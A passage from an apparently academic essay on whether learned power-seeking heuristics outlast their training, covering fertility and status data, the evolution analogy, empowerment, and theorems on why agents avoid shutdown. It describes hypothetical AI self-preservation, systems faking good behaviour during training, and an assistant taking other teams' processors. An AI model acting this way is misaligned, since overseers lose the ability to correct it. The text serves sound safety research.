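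Kolk's shorter account, *Income and fertility*, attributes much of the link to the low incomes of people without children. The results for women also depend on what counts as income. The figures above include parental leave and child allowances, which the state pays mostly to mothers. When only earnings from work were counted, the link was positive only for the youngest women in the study. *Trading off or having it all?* (Boschini, Håkanson and colleagues, 2011) found a similar change among Swedes born between 1945 and 1962, as career and family increasingly went together for men and conflicted less for women.

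*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* (Stulp, Sear and colleagues, 2016) used a US survey that began in 1979 with 12,686 people born between 1957 and 1964, and counted the surviving children of participants who had reached at least 45. White and Hispanic men with higher incomes had more children, while black men with higher incomes had fewer. Women with higher incomes had fewer children in all three groups. By contrast, white women and black men with higher net worth (assets minus debts) tended to have more children.

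These American results call for some caution. Women reported 7 percent more surviving children than men did, probably partly because men left out some of theirs. Among white participants, two-child families were about twice as common as they would have been if everyone had the same expected number of children and family sizes differed only by chance. If most people aim for two children, income cannot make much difference to how many they have.

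*Salaries, degrees, and babies* compared people in Japan born between 1943 and 1975 by education. Men with a university degree were more likely to have children than men without one in every cohort except the oldest. Women with a degree were less likely to have children in the cohorts born between 1956 and 1970, but the difference was not significant in the other cohorts with data.

| Population | Measure of status | Men | Women |
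|---|---|---|---|
| 33 nonindustrial societies | Strength, hunting, wealth or influence | Higher reproductive success (correlation 0.19) | Not studied |
| Sweden, born 1940–70 | Lifetime disposable income | More children in every cohort | Fewer children at first, more in later cohorts |
| United States, born 1957–64 | Income | More children if white or Hispanic, fewer if black | Fewer children |
| Japan, born 1943–75 | University degree | More likely to have children, except in the oldest cohort | Less likely to have children if born 1956–70 |

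One explanation for the negative links is that people with higher wages lose more income when they take time off work to care for children. Where mothers do most of the childcare, this loss falls mainly on women. Having children also often reduces what women earn, so the causation can run the other way. Sweden makes it easier than many countries to combine a job with children, so its recent pattern may not appear elsewhere.

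The women and men in these studies could be equally good at reaching the target and still get different reproductive benefits. An American woman and a Swedish man born in 1960 might both have risen to well-paid jobs, but his income would predict more children than average and hers fewer. Their careers alone would not show which of them was getting the drive's original benefit. Stulp and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must measure reproduction before calling modern behavior mismatched, rather than assume that the environment has changed too much.

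### Did people reason their way to status?

The fertility data cannot show why people seek status. A couple who work long hours and choose to have one child may be reasoning well about what they want, since they need not want many descendants. They may have noticed that money pays for a home and that a good reputation brings opportunities. They would then need no inherited drive to pursue either, as in the argument for instrumental convergence.

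This explanation easily accounts for much of what people do, such as dropping worthless currencies, leaving prestigious jobs that pay too little, and learning which qualifications employers want. It has more trouble with people who keep pursuing a target that no longer serves any apparent purpose, such as a miser who will never spend his savings or a childless writer who longs for fame after death. Lea and Webley also cite research in which people who sought happiness through wealth and possessions tended not to find it. This is weaker evidence, since those people may have reasoned carefully from a false belief about what would make them happy.

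The two explanations can both be true of the same person. A medical student may have inherited a wish for respect, learned from her parents that people respect doctors, and then reasoned about which courses to take to become one. It is hard to tell how much the drive and the reasoning each contribute, because a student who wanted only the salary would take the same courses.

People can stay competent in surroundings their ancestors never met because they can learn new skills to serve an old drive. Knowing how to track an animal doesn't help anyone pass an anatomy exam, and attracting a million subscribers takes different skills from charming a village. The human cases therefore support the claim that competence can outlast the original benefit, but mainly for agents that keep learning. An agent with the same drive but only its old skills might want status just as much in a new setting and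 not know how to get it.

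## How far evolution is a guide to trained networks

Natural selection shaped human drives over many thousands of generations, whereas developers shape the habits of AI systems in much less time and by a different process. Some of the best-known warnings about AI nevertheless start from human evolution, so it matters how much the two processes have in common.

### The argument from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI safety researchers, rely heavily on the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favored genes that led to more descendants, but it produced people who want sweet food, sex and company, and few of them try to spread their genes as widely as they can. Once people had good contraceptives, they used them to have sex without having children. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI system trained for one thing may end up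 wanting another. They expect a very capable system of this kind would cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing what it wanted.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a companion page to the book, uses squirrels to explain how the gap arises. A squirrel that understood winter could store nuts as part of a plan to survive until spring and mate. But its ancestors had to get through the winter long before any of them had a brain capable of such a plan. An urge to bury nuts, which is a power-seeking heuristic, was much easier for evolution to produce, and animals with the urge survived more often. Squirrels still bury nuts because they have the urge, and in the few studies that have measured recovery, they failed to recover more than 70 percent of the nuts.

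Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks. It changes a network's weights in small steps that improve its score, so it tends to strengthen whatever already works slightly better. They think chatbots acquired an urge to flatter this way. People gave high ratings to answers that pleased them, and the ratings could not distinguish a system that aimed to help from one that aimed to be called helpful.

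They also expect the gap to widen as systems become more capable. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what was good for them became a big one when people invented Oreos and Doritos. Yudkowsky had earlier argued that abilities might carry over to new settings better than aims. An engineer with a false belief about rockets will build rockets that crash, and can learn from the crashes. But a couple who use contraception get what they wanted, so nothing pushes them back toward having more children. Soares uses the term "sharp left turn" for the point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behavior does not.

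The argument contains four claims: selecting for one result can produce a mind with other aims, those aims will differ greatly from the selected result, developers will not foresee how they differ, and the outcome will be disastrous. Human evolution might be good evidence for the first claim and poor evidence for the rest.

### Values learned within a lifetime

Quintin Pope, one of the developers of shard theory, thinks learning within a lifetime is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is. Evolution shaped people's values indirectly, through genes that influence how a brain learns and which experiences it finds rewarding. People then acquired their values through what happened to them. Gradient descent changes the network itself, much as experience changes the connections in a brain.

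Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares ancestral and modern people to two separate training runs, in which similar systems learn from different data. Modern people grow up in the modern environment instead of moving there from the savanna. A child who loves ice cream has eaten it and found it rewarding, so her love of it is not a finished system's response to something new.

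The objection works against simple uses of the sugar story, but it does not apply to Churchill's accident, which came from a habit he had learned during his lifetime. Such learning can therefore cause mismatch too.

Evolution also remains relevant to the design of rewards. The circuits that make sweetness pleasant evolved when sugar was scarce. Developers likewise write a scoring rule with certain situations in mind, and if they keep training with it after those situations change, they may reinforce behavior they no longer want. This problem of outdated rewards differs from Churchill's case, which involved an outdated habit.

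Pope has another reason for thinking evolution's failure need not recur. None of our distant ancestors had the concept of genetic fitness, so they could not differ in how much they cared about it, and selection could not favour those who cared more. Language models learn a great deal from text about what people want. Training could in principle use this knowledge, although a system that understands its developers' wishes may still not act on them.

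### The arithmetic of brain updates

Pope's explanation of the sudden growth in human abilities depends on a rough calculation. He assumes that a brain updates what it has learned twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. One brain therefore makes roughly 1.2 billion updates per generation, while natural selection updates the species' genes once.

In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns disappears when it dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, each generation adds the equivalent of about 120,000 brain updates to shared knowledge. Pope concludes that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

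On this account, human progress sped up because culture began to let people accumulate the vast amount they were already learning. To repeat this, a developer would have to create a learner inside the training process with no human values in its goals, give it billions of times more learning than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, and that it would also be a wasteful way to make a system more capable.

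The numbers are guesses, and there is no common unit for comparing a change in a brain with a change in a gene pool. But even if Pope had overestimated the gap a hundredfold, culture would still be 1,000 times faster. More importantly, the calculation covers only how fast abilities grow, not what the learners will want. An AI system could improve gradually and still have habits that misfire.

Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, which looks a little more like a learner inside a learner. The resemblance is limited, because developers can score the reasoning as well as the answer, while evolution cannot copy an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. A model also starts each chain of reasoning with everything training has put into its weights, whereas a newborn starts learning almost from the beginning.

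Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed this debate in January 2025, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he thinks Pope's account of human progress leaves out an important ability: people not only pass ideas on but also judge which ones make sense and build on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Byrnes did not think the AI systems of the time could do this to any significant degree. Once systems can, he expects them to keep finding options their developers never considered.

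He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who builds humans 100,000 years ago. She gives them a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as a dislike of pain and a liking for sweet food, and adjusts the design until they do well in Africa. She then leaves, and when she returns today, she finds people playing video games indoors, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and using birth control. These results would have surprised Ev even though she knew every detail of the drives and the learning algorithm.

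The story avoids Pope's main objection, because Ev's drives correspond to the rewards developers choose and human learning corresponds to training. But Ev was absent for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems, test them and intervene. Byrnes accepts that this makes a big difference, though he doubts people will keep checking every step once systems can do long projects alone.

Byrnes also gives the case for optimism, which is that judging an outcome is often easier than knowing how to bring it about. Someone who doesn't know how to create a new plague can still be firmly against creating one, so people could teach an AI system preferences about things that neither they nor the system can yet do. He replies that this works only if the system's motivation survives the new ideas and options it discovers, and he is mostly pessimistic that it will. Ev's surprise is not evidence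 of how likely the motivation is to survive, because she tried nothing like the methods developers now use.

### A shifting target

A different reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that evolution never trained humans for one thing. When soot darkened English cities during the Industrial Revolution, dark peppered moths were harder for birds to see and became more common. When the air became cleaner, light moths became more common again. Some bacteria go through a longer cycle. A strain that makes both a poison and its antidote kills its rivals. Once every survivor is immune, making the poison wastes energy, and later so does making the antidote. When both have become rare, a poisonous strain can spread again.

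On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection currently favors a trait, whereas the score in an AI training run is a fixed target. Selection gave people many separate desires, including for sex, for children and for their children's survival, and most people still have them. Limiting the number of children is not new, since some foraging peoples did so by infanticide. By this argument, if developers trained a system for a single purpose throughout, its behavior should stay closer to that purpose than ours has to reproduction.

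The moths are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Selection favored dark wings and then light ones, in both cases because moths with those wings survived and left more offspring. A program that learns Go by playing against itself also has to change tactics as its opponents improve, although its reward for winning never changes.

A system may not learn its training objective even when that objective stays constant. The game agent that hoarded keys had received the same reward, for opening boxes, throughout its training. A fixed objective removes one source of confusion, but two different rules can still earn the same score. Real objectives also vary, because developers often train a model in several stages and different people may rate the same answer differently.

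### Has evolution succeeded?

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell denies that evolution failed to align humans. He suggests judging evolution by how many copies of human genes exist. By that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence usually made species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilizations, perhaps built by dinosaurs, but we have found none.

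Critics commenting on the post replied that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose a gene helps its carriers outbreed everyone else but reduces a population from a million to ten. If all ten survivors carry it, the gene has succeeded by the critics' standard but done terribly by Cannell's. The critics also argued that the people with the most freedom to choose tend to have fewer children. This is too simple, since Swedish men with higher lifetime incomes have more children than poorer men. Sperm banks are a clearer test, because a man can have dozens of children through them with little effort or expense, yet very few men try.

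The two sides are answering different questions, one about the species and the other about individuals. Humans have spread over the planet, so their inherited drives did not ruin the species when its abilities grew. But individual people do not aim to spread their genes, and most ignore an easy new way to do so when one appears. Cannell accepts that the mechanisms that lead people to spread their genes may fail in most individuals, but considers this irrelevant if the species does well. A developer could not dismiss such failures in a system that controlled something important, because a single one might do great harm.

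### What the two processes share

An analogy supports a prediction only if whatever caused the outcome in one case is also present in the other. Engineers can use an electrical circuit to study how a spring moves because nearly the same equations describe both. Pope's example of a failed analogy is a company whose cars sometimes explode because it has fitted them with landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers should still worry about fuel tanks exploding, but this company's accidents are no evidence that their cars will explode.

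Pope concludes that evolution should play no part in forecasts about AI. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, a critique by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, he rejects both the inference from a human leap in abilities to an AI leap and attempts to keep using evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI. His standard does not support such a broad conclusion, because AI training shares some of the causes of mismatch. Natural selection and gradient descent both select by results and can produce behavior that depends on cues, although they differ in other ways.

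| | Natural selection | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Genes, which affect how brains learn | The network's weights |
| Source of data | Life in the ancestral environment | Mostly human text and artificial tasks |
| Oversight | None | Developers test the system and can change its rewards |
| Speed | One round per generation | Many updates in a single training run |
| Correction after the environment changes | Over many generations | Retraining, if someone notices the problem |

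In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another companion page to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that networks differ from evolved species, most obviously in their data. Networks do not have to find mates or cooperate in bands of hunter-gatherers. Yudkowsky and Soares do not find this reassuring, because they think love and friendship arose from exactly those conditions. But their point also weakens the analogy, because if human drives depended so much on the details of human evolution, they are a poor guide to the drives a network will develop.

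The squirrel story also depends on squirrels being unable to understand winter, which is why they needed an urge to hoard. AI training only partly shares this condition. A language model usually learns about the world from text before developers start rewarding its behavior, so gradient descent can build on that knowledge as well as on blind urges. It may still reinforce a crude habit if that is the easiest way to improve the score.

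*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the book, compares training to animal breeding, where a person oversees the selection. A dog breeder who wants gentle dogs can choose the parents, test the puppies with strangers and stop breeding from those that bite, whereas natural selection has no such tests. But the breeder still selects by what she sees, so a dog that is gentle only when its owner is present will pass every test the owner attends.

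Trained networks can also be corrected much faster than evolved species. At 25 years a generation, only about 15 generations have passed since sugar was a luxury for the rich in England, so natural selection has had little time to change people's tastes. A developer who finds that an assistant hoards processors can retrain it. Retraining helps most when the problem is visible and does little damage before anyone notices.

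Some lessons of mismatch still apply despite these differences. A process that selects by results cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same results. This is true of training a network, as it is of the evolution of an insect that lays its eggs on solar panels. More varied data and better tests reduce the number of such cases, but they cannot separate rules that give the same results on all of them.

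Evolution does not support the stronger conclusions about trained networks. How far an AI system's aims will differ from its developers' depends on its data, its rewards and how often developers correct it, so we can infer little about this from the number of people who use contraception. If Pope is right about what caused the sudden rise of human culture, that rise is weak evidence for a similar jump in AI. Evolution also does not show that developers will be unable to repair a bad habit, since natural selection involves no search for bad habits.

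Human ambition is also weak evidence that networks will seek power. People may want status because it helped their ancestors to have children, and a network has no such ancestors. The squirrel shows that selecting for results can produce a habit of gathering resources without an understanding of what they are for. Whether training produces such a habit in a network depends on how often gathering resources improves the network's score.

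## Why gathering resources and keeping options open may work almost everywhere

A network could learn to hoard processors without representing what they are for, just as a squirrel need not know why it stores nuts. But training would favor the habit only if the processors had helped with the network's tasks. That usefulness does not depend on evolution. Carlsmith points out that the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't either, in reply to people who think AI systems will lack human ambition because they lack our evolutionary history.

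If power is useful for almost everything, a heuristic for gathering it might keep working far from the environment where it was learned. That would undermine the argument that power-seeking heuristics stay narrow. Having more money, more time or more ways out of a room seems to help in most places, whatever one is trying to do. To assess this claim, we need a way to measure an agent's options that does not depend on its goals.

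### Counting what an agent can bring about

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, expect most people to say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. People seem to rely on a general preference for being prepared, since they don't imagine their whole lives with and without a corkscrew before answering. The concept of empowerment is an attempt to quantify preparedness.

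An agent's empowerment is the channel capacity from its actions to its later observations. Channel capacity is a term from information theory for the most information that a channel, such as a noisy telephone line, can reliably carry. Here the agent puts information in by choosing actions and gets it out through its own senses:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing *A*, of [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

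*A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is what the agent observes afterwards. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about that observation in bits, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. The difference between the two is large if the agent's choices strongly affect what it observes. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

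Suppose an agent on a large grid can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay put. Over two steps it has 25 possible sequences of actions, but many of them end on the same square. In the open it can reach 13 squares: its own, four that are one move away and eight that are two moves away. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. In a corner it can reach only six squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. If it could perceive only which row it was in, it could distinguish just five outcomes in the open, and its empowerment there would be about 2.3 bits. An agent whose choices make no difference to anything it can observe has an empowerment of zero, which Salge and his co-authors treat as equivalent to death.

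An agent that always moved toward higher empowerment would leave the corner even if it had no reason to be elsewhere. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, compare this to a goalkeeper who waits for a penalty kick in the middle of the goal. They calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 squares, where moves sometimes went in a random direction. The values they plotted ranged from the equivalent of about 5 distinct results to about 16, and were generally high in the center and low in the corners. Although the calculation included no information about the goal of delivering passengers, empowerment also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the taxi, around the destination, because the taxi could do things there that it could not do elsewhere.

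Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as local, universal and task-independent. It is local because the agent needs to know only how its own surroundings respond to its actions. It is universal because researchers can calculate it for any agent and environment that they can describe with probabilities, and task-independent because the calculation includes no goal or reward. Their examples are money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. The same method applies to all three, although they have little in common physically. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose empowerment as a way to distinguish degrees of agency in AI systems.

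"Universal" here means that one can calculate empowerment for any agent, not that every agent benefits from having more of it. Salge and his co-authors do suggest a benefit for animals. They argue that selection gives animals too little feedback to fit their behavior to every situation, so it may have given them a general preference for situations where they can do a lot. Pain is a similar shortcut, since a burned animal moves away from the fire without calculating its risk of death. But they present the idea as a hypothesis and say that the work so far does not establish it. Showing that options are useful requires considering the agent's goals again.

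### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do this by averaging over many possible goals. Alex Turner, the lead author, later helped to develop shard theory. The paper models the world as a finite set of states, with actions that take the agent from one to another. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. The power of a state *s* is how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many reward functions:

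power(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × the average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*, *R*) is the highest total reward an agent could collect from *s* onward under the reward function *R*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values each step relative to the one before. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's present state, which it can no longer affect. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average reward per step.

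Suppose an agent reaches a fork where the left branch leads to one end state and the right branch leads to a junction with three. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it enters. The reward of each state is an independent random number, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The end state on the left is worth 1/2 on average, while the best of the three on the right is worth 3/4 on average, because the best of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1). The right branch therefore has more power. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so going right is the best choice three times in four for an agent that cares about the long run.

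The conclusion does not depend on rewards being uniform. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of these arrangements and on the right in 18. Turner and his co-authors prove a more general theorem. It applies when the long-run outcomes on one branch include a copy of those on the other, meaning a set with the same structure but different states. For any reward function, the branch with more outcomes is then best under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the other branch is. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. In many such models, most reward functions therefore make avoiding shutdown optimal.

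However, this preference depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that cares only about its very next reward is equally likely to prefer either branch, regardless of how many end states lie behind the junction. The theorem also concerns where an agent ends up rather than every step on the way. Turner and colleagues give an example environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

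### An abstract rule and its local cues

Now suppose we swap the branches, so that the three end states are on the left. An agent with the habit "go right" now chooses the branch with the best end state only one time in four, while an agent with the rule "go where more outcomes are reachable" turns left and still chooses it three times in four.

Nobody could have told these agents apart by watching them at the original fork. Going right was a local cue that stood in for the abstract rule, just as "look left" stood in for "look toward the nearest lane of traffic" when Churchill crossed English roads. The usefulness of options supports the claim that the abstract rule works widely, but it doesn't support the same claim about the particular cues an agent has learned to follow instead.

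| Local cue | Why it usually goes with more options | When it stops doing so |
|---|---|---|
| The right-hand branch | Three end states lie behind it | Someone swaps the branches |
| The middle of the grid | There is room to move in every direction | Someone puts up walls around it |
| Banknotes | People accept them in exchange for many things | The currency collapses |
| Spare processors | They allow more attempts at a task | The task needs almost no computation |

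Some cues work in many more settings than others. The right-hand branch is a useful cue in only one maze, whereas banknotes work across a whole country and processors help with many computing tasks. An agent that has learned to collect something so widely useful may succeed in many new settings without learning the abstract rule.

Whether training produces the abstract rule depends partly on how much the training environment varies. If the right branch is always the larger one, "go right" and the abstract rule both find the branch with the best end state 75 percent of the time, so reward favors neither. If the right branch is larger at only 80 percent of forks, "go right" succeeds 65 percent of the time (0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 25), while the abstract rule still succeeds 75 percent of the time. Reward then favors the abstract rule, but a ten-point advantage may not be enough for training to produce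 it if it is much harder to learn.

The abstract rule also takes a lot of computation to apply. With five possible actions, an agent on the grid has 25 sequences to consider two steps ahead and nearly ten million ten steps ahead. Many sequences lead to the same place, so an efficient method could avoid much of this work, but an agent in a less orderly world would also have to learn what its actions do. An agent that can't do this much computation is likely to learn to respond to open space, money or spare processors instead of counting its options.

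### From ideal agents to trained ones

Turner's theorem assumes that agents always find the best course of action, which trained systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with a weaker one, that the way an agent makes decisions is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

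The video game Pac-Man illustrates the idea. Suppose the player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign the values. Death is best in two of them and fruit in the other four. Survival can also be the more common result when the agent doesn't choose the best outcome. For example, an agent whose setting is a number from 1 to 6, and which dies only if the number is 1, survives under five of the six settings although it isn't pursuing anything. In general, if each setting that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has *n* rearrangements of its own that lead to the larger set, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller.

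The result does not cover a decision-maker that takes the same action whatever its settings, such as an agent that has learned the habit "go right." The training process that produced the habit may still be retargetable, because different rewards could have produced a different habit. Turner and Tadepalli draw this distinction, treating retargetability as a property of the training process and power-seeking as a property of the trained agent. Their result is therefore about which behavior training tends to produce in a given environment, not what a learned habit will do after someone swaps the branches.

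Whether most settings lead the agent to survive also depends on what the settings can redirect. Suppose that four of the player's five possible first actions in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge lead to death. If the settings redirect only the choice of the next action, most of them will lead the agent to pick a fatal one. Most settings will lead it to survive only if they redirect it among long-term outcomes, most of which require it to stay alive.

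A learning algorithm must also be good enough to find those outcomes. DQN, an early algorithm for training game-playing networks, could not train agents to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards would not have made them leave. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would train an agent to stay in the first room for the key if keys earned more reward than swords, and to leave for the sword if swords earned more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

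Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove the theorem most relevant to new environments in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns a goal from what they call the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards in training. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown, and prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that it is likely to avoid shutdown.

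The fork roughly shows how this could happen. Suppose training never included any of the four end states, and the lone end state on the left is shutdown. The training rewards then don't determine which end state is best. If the agent's goal is equally likely to rank any of the four highest, there is only a one in four chance that it favors shutdown. But this requires a goal that assigns values to states the agent has never encountered. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training produces such a goal, whereas a habit of turning right doesn't rank end states.

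Ngo and colleagues argue that training could reinforce acquiring resources because so many tasks require them. Their argument does not involve counting possible goals. The variety of tasks matters because it can separate the general rule of acquiring resources from the cues present in any one task. Suppose an assistant can get processors through a menu in one task, by writing to a colleague in another and by closing old programs in a third. A general tendency to look for more computing power earns extra reward in all three tasks, while a habit tied to the menu earns it only in the first.

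Power-seeking could also arise through planning. A system with unintended goals might understand that its supervisors would penalize it for pursuing those goals openly, so it would behave well during training. This would earn high reward, which would reinforce the goals that led it to behave well. Such a system would seek power because it had worked out that power was useful, and it might start when it noticed that training was over.

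The strength of both arguments depends on what developers reward. If an automatic scorer subtracts points for wasted processors, for example, acquiring more processors is no longer a reliable way to score well. Experiments are needed to determine how far actual language models have learned such tendencies.

### What counting goals can predict

The theorems rely on counting states, so their conclusions depend on what counts as a separate state. In a hypothetical example from Thorstad, developers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there.

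Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is to accept that agents would head for Dreamland, which would also give us an easy way to make them harmless. The other is to say that an intelligent agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this abandons the method of counting states, because the agent would then treat Dreamland much like shutdown. The second response seems right, since more outcomes help an agent only if its goals distinguish between them. For example, if an agent on a grid wants only to stay warm and every square has the same temperature, it gains nothing by leaving the corner, even though leaving would increase its empowerment.

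In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly selected desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on humans' ability to override AI systems, he found a bias toward "choices which afford more choices later on" and another toward keeping one's present desires. These are only tendencies, and he concluded that we should not give better than even odds that such an agent will choose to promote its own survival. This may seem to conflict with Turner's result because a model with a single shutdown state leaves out the many ways the world could go on without the agent, and the agent may care which of them happens.

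Gallow also doubts that a preference for having options would lead an agent to disempower people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. An agent can also favor keeping an option available without trying to make its survival as certain as possible.

Thorstad's most basic objection is that we cannot learn what an agent will do by rearranging its values. He imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that does not show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, without making him much more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI system's values come from its training, and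 a system that can learn about morality may be much more likely to end up with some values than with others.

Turner and his co-authors partly accept this. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power under their conditions if we have no other information, but that designers usually try to specify a good one. Thorstad also points out that their proofs cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and that they only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

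His objection is convincing as a warning against predicting a system's goals by counting, but less convincing against the claim that gathering resources often works. A company's office assistant may get a different task every hour from a different employee, so averaging over many goals describes its actual situation. When the next task is unknown, the assistant is usually better off with ten processors than with one. But its tasks are not a random sample of all possible tasks, and if nearly all of them are short emails, the other nine processors will make little difference.

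Another problem is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so we can't always say which of two positions gives more power. The comparison is easier when one position makes available everything that another does and more. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers agents that maximize expected utility and whose goals we know nothing about, and finds that such an agent is more likely to choose the position with more options in these cases. Survival roughly fits this description, since a living agent can usually produce the same outcome as if it were dead by doing nothing. So does free information, which an agent can always ignore.

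Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions by power could predict which position such agents tend to choose. To see why, suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have either a shield or a lever. The shield lets the agent rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The lever lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

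| Agent's goals | Expected utility with the shield | Expected utility with the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please takes the shield to protect itself from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please takes the lever to get the best chance of the one good outcome. We therefore can't apply the rule "take the more powerful position" here until we know something about the agent's goals.

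The difficulty shrinks as power becomes nearly absolute, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would have both the shield and the lever. Tarsney concludes that the usefulness of power is a better guide to what agents will do if they have a good chance of such power than if they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have to deal with others. Seeking power there is also risky and means giving up things such as a quiet private life.

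### When extra options do harm

In Turner's model, keeping an option available doesn't reduce the agent's reward, but real options often need upkeep. Suppose an agent can keep any number of end states available, with random rewards as before, but upkeep subtracts 0.04 for each. With one end state, it can expect 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46. Its best choice is to keep four, for an expected 0.80 − 0.16 = 0.64. With ten it can expect only about 0.51, and with twenty about 0.15, much less than with just one. Each new option adds less than the one before, while the upkeep per option stays the same. A heuristic of always acquiring more options will therefore eventually lower the agent's expected reward, even where the first few were worth having.

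An agent that weighs several aims against each other is likely to stop gathering resources even earlier. Thorstad and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) both object that predictions of unlimited power-seeking tend to overlook such trade-offs.

Other agents can make an option harmful even if it is free. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the usual instrumental goals have exceptions, especially when other agents' actions depend on the agent's goals or other properties. Suppose a factory wants a custom machine that is worth 150 to it and would cost a supplier 60 to build. They agree on a price of 100. If the factory can change the price later, it can wait until the machine is finished and then offer 10, because nobody else has any use for it. The supplier foresees this and refuses to build the machine, so the factory gains nothing. If the factory instead gives up the option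 to change the price by binding itself to pay 100, it gets the machine and gains 50.

Other agents may also retaliate. Suppose the office assistant has 20 processors and can take 5 more from another team, with a one in three chance that the administrators will notice and revoke all its access. If it takes them, it will have an average of about 17 processors, fewer than the 20 it started with. In training, it may have taken only processors that nobody else wanted. An assistant that gains a lot of power may also change how people around it behave, so that the cues it learned to use are no longer reliable.

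Defenders of the usefulness of power can reply that the factory and the assistant never really gained options, because the factory's freedom to change the price made it lose the chance to get the machine, and the assistant's extra processors put the rest at risk. This is true, but it changes the meaning of "options" to everything an agent can achieve after all the drawbacks and after everyone else has reacted. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Gallow warns that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks makes its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney defends simple definitions of power as useful idealizations, partly because they help explain why an agent might accept drawbacks or risks to gain it.

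The broader meaning also creates a practical problem for a learned heuristic. To know how many options it had in this sense, the factory would have to predict what its supplier would do, and the assistant would have to predict what the administrators would do. An assistant that requests processors whenever it sees spare ones makes no such predictions. It will do well where spare processors happen to be cheap and unclaimed.

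## What reinforcement-learning agents do outside their training environment

Computer games are convenient for studying what happens to learned habits in a changed environment, because an experimenter can alter one regularity and keep the rest of the game the same. The best-known experiment of this kind changed the position of a coin.

### A coin in the wrong place

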